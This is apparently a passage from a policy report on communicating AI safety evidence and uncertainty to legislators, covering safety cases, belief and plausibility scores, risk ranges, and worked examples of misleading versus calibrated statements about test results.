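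Of the formats described here, this one best preserves a finding's scope, because the main claim has to specify the use. It also shows which steps are weak. If a conclusion depends on four steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only about 66%. Readers could easily miss that in a summary of four fairly strong points.

A safety case can be hundreds of pages long, and a busy legislator may read only the claim at the top. Writers who already believe a system is safe can also treat the safety case as paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that a widespread assumption the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined its safety case. The manufacturer had left about 40% of the hazards open and hadn't made this clear to its customer.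 A one-page summary should therefore list the unresolved hazards directly below the main claim.

Many AI products run on another company's model, which that company can change without notice, so a safety case may describe a system that no longer exists. Developers also often argue that a system is no worse than current practice, even though nobody has established that current practice is safe. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of approved safety cases, which would let oversight bodies see what changed between versions.

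### Belief and plausibility

Formats based on probability work poorly when nobody has a well-supported probability to report. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET brief for policymakers, Lohn (2026) recommends reporting two numbers, belief and plausibility. Belief measures the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You can be sure of only one star, so your belief in rolling a star is 1/6. All three unseen sides might have stars too, so the plausibility is 4/6. If you guess that the unseen sides resemble the others, the probability is 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 shows how much you don't know, which is lost if you report only the 1/3.

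For AI, an expert's view becomes three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then:

- belief = C
- plausibility = C + I, which is the same as 1 − N
- probability = C / (C + N)

Very different views can produce the same probability. Someone with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0 knows everything relevant and puts the probability at 25%. Someone with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996 knows almost nothing and also gets 25%, but with a plausibility of 99.7%.

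Lohn also shows how to combine two experts. Suppose expert A puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% and expert B puts it at 20%, and an analyst considers each of them only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies A's 15% and remaining 85% by 0.3, which gives C = 0.045 and N = 0.255, and assigns the other 0.7 to ignorance. The same steps give B 0.06, 0.24 and 0.7. The analyst then multiplies each of A's numbers by each of B's:

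| | B: catastrophe (0.06) | B: no catastrophe (0.24) | B: ignorance (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.045) | 0.0027, for | 0.0108, conflict | 0.0315, for |
| A: no catastrophe (0.255) | 0.0153, conflict | 0.0612, against | 0.1785, against |
| A: ignorance (0.7) | 0.0420, for | 0.1680, against | 0.4900, unknown |

Where one expert has a view and the other doesn't know, the cell is marked with that view. The cells marked "for" add up to 0.0762, those marked "against" to 0.4077, and the conflict to 0.0261. Under Yager's rule, the analyst treats the conflict as more ignorance, so belief is 7.6% and plausibility is 0.0762 + the remaining 0.49 + 0.0261, or about 59%. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and divides everything else by 0.9739 so that it adds up to 1. Belief is then 7.8% and plausibility is 58%.

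The two rules give nearly the same result here, but the analyst's other choices can change it greatly, even though the experts' estimates stay at 15% and 20%. If the analyst trusts both experts fully and treats their remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, belief rises to 32% and plausibility to 100%. If the analyst treats those remainders as certainty that there will be no catastrophe, belief falls to 3% or 4%, depending on the rule. A committee that receives a combined belief should therefore ask for each expert's estimate and the reasons for the analyst's choices.

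Both rules also assume that the experts are independent, but two people who have read the same papers are not. Lohn acknowledges that the results can be paradoxical. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion. Each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Dempster's rule discards everything they disagree about, so it gives a 100% chance that the patient has a tumour.

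The vocabulary is also risky because a headline could present "99.7% plausible" as near-certain doom, when the figure means only that there is almost no evidence either way. Lohn expects that high ignorance may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and motivate stronger policy. It is hard to find any test of how ordinary readers interpret the pair.

Lohn's practical advice doesn't depend on the formulas. Legislators should keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence for the catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. A witness with no probability to offer, like Morgan Dwyer in New York, could still answer both questions.

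### Ranges with reasons

Another approach keeps probabilities but gives a range and states how good the evidence behind it is. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, tried this on a language model that ranked the CVs of equally qualified Black and white men. When they counted a ranking as unfair if one group's selection rate was less than 80% of the other's, the model was unfair about 55% of the time. With a cutoff of about 67%, it was unfair about 21% of the time. The choice of cutoff mattered far more than sampling error, which was only one or two percentage points in each case. They suggested reporting a chance of harm between 19.67% and 56.70%, with a note that the underlying knowledge was weak.

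The note is essential because the range comes from only two definitions, and a third could give a figure outside it. The decimals are also more precise than weak knowledge allows, so "roughly 20% to 57%" would be better.

Wilson and colleagues put such findings on an "AI Risk Report Card", which describes the activity, the harm, its severity, the chance variation and the gaps in knowledge. Their example ends with an overall rating of "very high risk", which they derive from moderate harm and high uncertainty. People may remember the rating and forget the reasons, as could happen with OpenAI's "Medium" for GPT-4o. Wilson and colleagues write that nobody has yet tested whether the card is useful.

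European food regulators give a certainty range in answer to a precise question. In a 2025 assessment, *Welfare of horses during killing for purposes other than slaughter*, experts stated how certain they were that a bolt gun with particular specifications would leave at least 99% of horses unconscious if used correctly. They answered 66% to 100%, and explained that nobody had validated the specifications on every category of horse.

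AI testers could similarly state how certain they are that fewer than one in 1,000 answers will be dangerous in real use. Unlike a 95% upper bound, that statement would account for doubts about the test itself as well as chance variation. Because it is a judgement, it should come with reasons, as it did for the horses.

The format can also produce a plain yes or no. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), points out that when officials want to hear "safe" or "not safe" instead of a probability, "safe" still implies some acceptable level of certainty. If officials define that level first, scientists can give an unqualified answer. For example, if a legislature defined "safe" as at least 95% certainty that fewer than one use in 10,000 fails, a witness could truthfully answer, "No, we haven't shown that." Without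 the definition, the witness has to guess what the legislator means by "safe."

A single range still can't describe a whole model. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend keeping separate records of what a model can do, how well its good behaviour survives attacks, and what its developer discloses. In a combined safety score, a good disclosure policy could offset weak safeguards. They also report the conditions behind each result. For a result about attacks, these include the model tested, the number of attempts, the attacker's level of access and who judged success. Where a study left out such details, they drew a narrower conclusion from it. Legislative staff could do the same with a company's report.

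### Aids that help officials use numbers

Even a clearly reported number may have too little influence on a decision. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US federal officials for the most they would pay for each of six hypothetical government programmes. The descriptions varied in how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted and whether it improved the final outcome or only an intermediate one. The study sampled 192 officials from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. When one programme had 10% more impact than another, the officials valued it only about 3% more.

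Toma and Bell tested two aids. The first showed two similar programmes side by side on the screen, and officials then valued a programme with 10% more impact nearly 6% more highly. The second was a calculator that converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected. It added no new information, but it raised the figure from its unaided level to about 5%. In a separate experiment with 500 members of the public, the two aids together had roughly twice the effect of one.

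These officials were valuing programmes rather than judging danger, and none of them were legislators. The aids also made people respond more to impact, which isn't quite the same as making better decisions. Still, both aids are easy to provide and would suit safety evidence. Suppose one model has no failures in 3,000 trials and another has three failures in 30,000. The first sounds safer when the results are heard separately. The table below shows them side by side, with figures calculated for a million uses a day.

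| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in trials | 0 in 3,000 | 3 in 30,000 |
| Measured rate, as failures a day | 0 | 100 |
| Upper bound, as failures a day | 1,000 | About 260 |

Model A may turn out to be better, but testers have much stronger evidence about Model B. A legislator who wants to limit the worst plausible outcome should prefer Model B until someone tests Model A more thoroughly.

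### Four ways to report a clean test

In this invented example, people ask an AI assistant a million questions a day about medicines. A failure is an answer that recommends a dangerous dose, and testers have found none in 3,000 independent trials.

| Version | Statement |
|---|---|
| Misleading reassurance | "The assistant has a 100% safety record across 3,000 tests." |
| Misleading alarm | "The assistant could give out 365,000 dangerous doses a year." |
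| Correct but opaque | "The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on per-query failure probability was 9.98 × 10⁻⁴ (x = 0, n = 3,000)." |

The reassurance is literally true, but many listeners will conclude that the assistant never fails. A company that made a similar statement about a catastrophic risk in California might also have to defend it under SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

The alarming figure comes from the same test. It is the upper bound, one in 1,000, multiplied by a million questions a day and 365 days. The arithmetic is right, but the figure is presented as a forecast even though it assumes the highest rate the test didn't rule out.

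The opaque version belongs in a technical appendix, where a statistician can check it. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* recommends writing differently for readers at the "entry", "informed" and "technical" levels. Most legislators need the informed version of a finding, with a link to the technical one.

A calibrated statement takes more space:

> In 3,000 trials, the assistant never recommended a dangerous dose. This puts the rate below one in 1,000 answers at 95% confidence, because at any higher rate we would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. People ask the assistant roughly a million questions a day. If those questions are like the ones we tested, it could give anywhere from zero to 1,000 dangerous answers a day. We tested single questions in English about adult doses of 200 common medicines. We did not test other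 languages, children's doses, long conversations or attempts to trick the assistant. If another 3,000 trials produced two or more dangerous answers, we would withdraw the claim that the rate is below one in 1,000.

The last sentence specifies two failures because the larger test would still lower the upper bound, to about 0.08%, if there were one failure in 6,000 trials, even though that failure would prove that the rate isn't zero. Two failures would raise the bound to just over 0.1%. By announcing this in advance, the testers make it harder to explain away a bad result later.

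The number of uses also has to match the test. If testers tried only requests for lethal doses, they should multiply the failure rate by the number of people who make such requests, not by the million who ask about medicines.

### Four ways to report "cannot rule out"

Writers have less guidance on reporting inconclusive assessments. EFSA lists them among eight ways scientists express uncertainty, but the research papers it selected for its guidance had no examples of how to communicate them.

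These illustrations use the hypothetical study with 40 volunteers.

| Version | Statement |
|---|---|
| Misleading reassurance | "A controlled study found no significant evidence that the model helps people make weapons." |
| Misleading alarm | "The model may raise a novice's chance of success by up to 45 percentage points." |
| Correct but opaque | "The difference in proportions was 0.15 (95% CI −0.15 to 0.45, p = 0.33), so we could not reject the null hypothesis." |

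The reassuring statement omits that the study was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. The alarming one gives only one end of the range. At the other end, the model makes people less successful. Both also equate a harmless laboratory task with making a weapon.

A calibrated version begins with what the testers don't know:

> We don't know whether the model helps novices. Nine of 20 volunteers completed the task with it, and six of 20 without it. Chance could explain that gap. At 95% confidence, the result is consistent with anything from a drop of 15 percentage points in the success rate to a rise of 45. The task was a harmless stand-in for one laboratory step, so the study can't show whether a novice could make a weapon. Our biologists think the model probably helps somewhat with this step, but they have low confidence in this because they have watched few novices use it.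 We have added safeguards because our policy requires them unless we can exclude the danger. If a study with 200 people in each group found no gap, we could exclude a gain of more than about 10 percentage points on this task, and we would review the safeguards.

The biologists' judgement and their confidence in it are in separate sentences, as ODNI requires. The statement also explains why there are safeguards, so that readers don't mistake the precaution for a finding. And it specifies what result would change the testers' minds.

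### Which elements have evidence behind them?

Nobody has tested either calibrated statement on readers, but researchers have tested some of the parts.

| Element | Evidence from readers |
|---|---|
| A count out of a named total | Helps people calculate, but can make a risk feel larger |
| A number beside or instead of a word | Improves understanding in large experiments, though many readers still err |
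| A numerical range | Costs little trust, but people hardly notice how wide it is |
| Failures a day at the expected scale | A similar conversion made federal officials more responsive to impact |
| Likelihood and confidence in separate sentences | Standard in US intelligence, where confusion continued |
| What the testers did and didn't cover | Explaining limits raised trust in one earthquake study, which is not a test of understanding |
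| What result would change the conclusion | US intelligence standards call for it, but reader tests are hard to find |

The effect of length is also unknown. Each statement takes about a minute to read aloud, and a hurried reader may skip parts of a longer text. EFSA has called for research on how such wording affects the decisions of officials who manage risks. A legislature's research staff could run a simple version of this research by giving each member one of two summaries of the same finding and asking what they think it means.

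### An answer short enough to quote

In a hearing, a witness may get one sentence, and a journalist may use only half of it. The calibrated statement about medicines would do badly, because its first sentence on its own is the misleading reassurance. A spoken answer should put the limit first:

> "We ran 3,000 tests in English and saw no dangerous answers, so the rate of such answers could be anywhere from zero to one in 1,000."

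Cut at the comma, the sentence still gives both ends of the range. It loses the confidence level and the daily total, which the witness can add if a legislator asks. For the study of novices, the equivalent is:

> "We don't know whether it helps novices, because 40 volunteers were too few to tell."

The first half of this one is also accurate on its own, and the second half shows the committee what to ask for next. The witness can then submit the full statement in writing, since METR's qualifiers reached the Commons committee intact in a letter.
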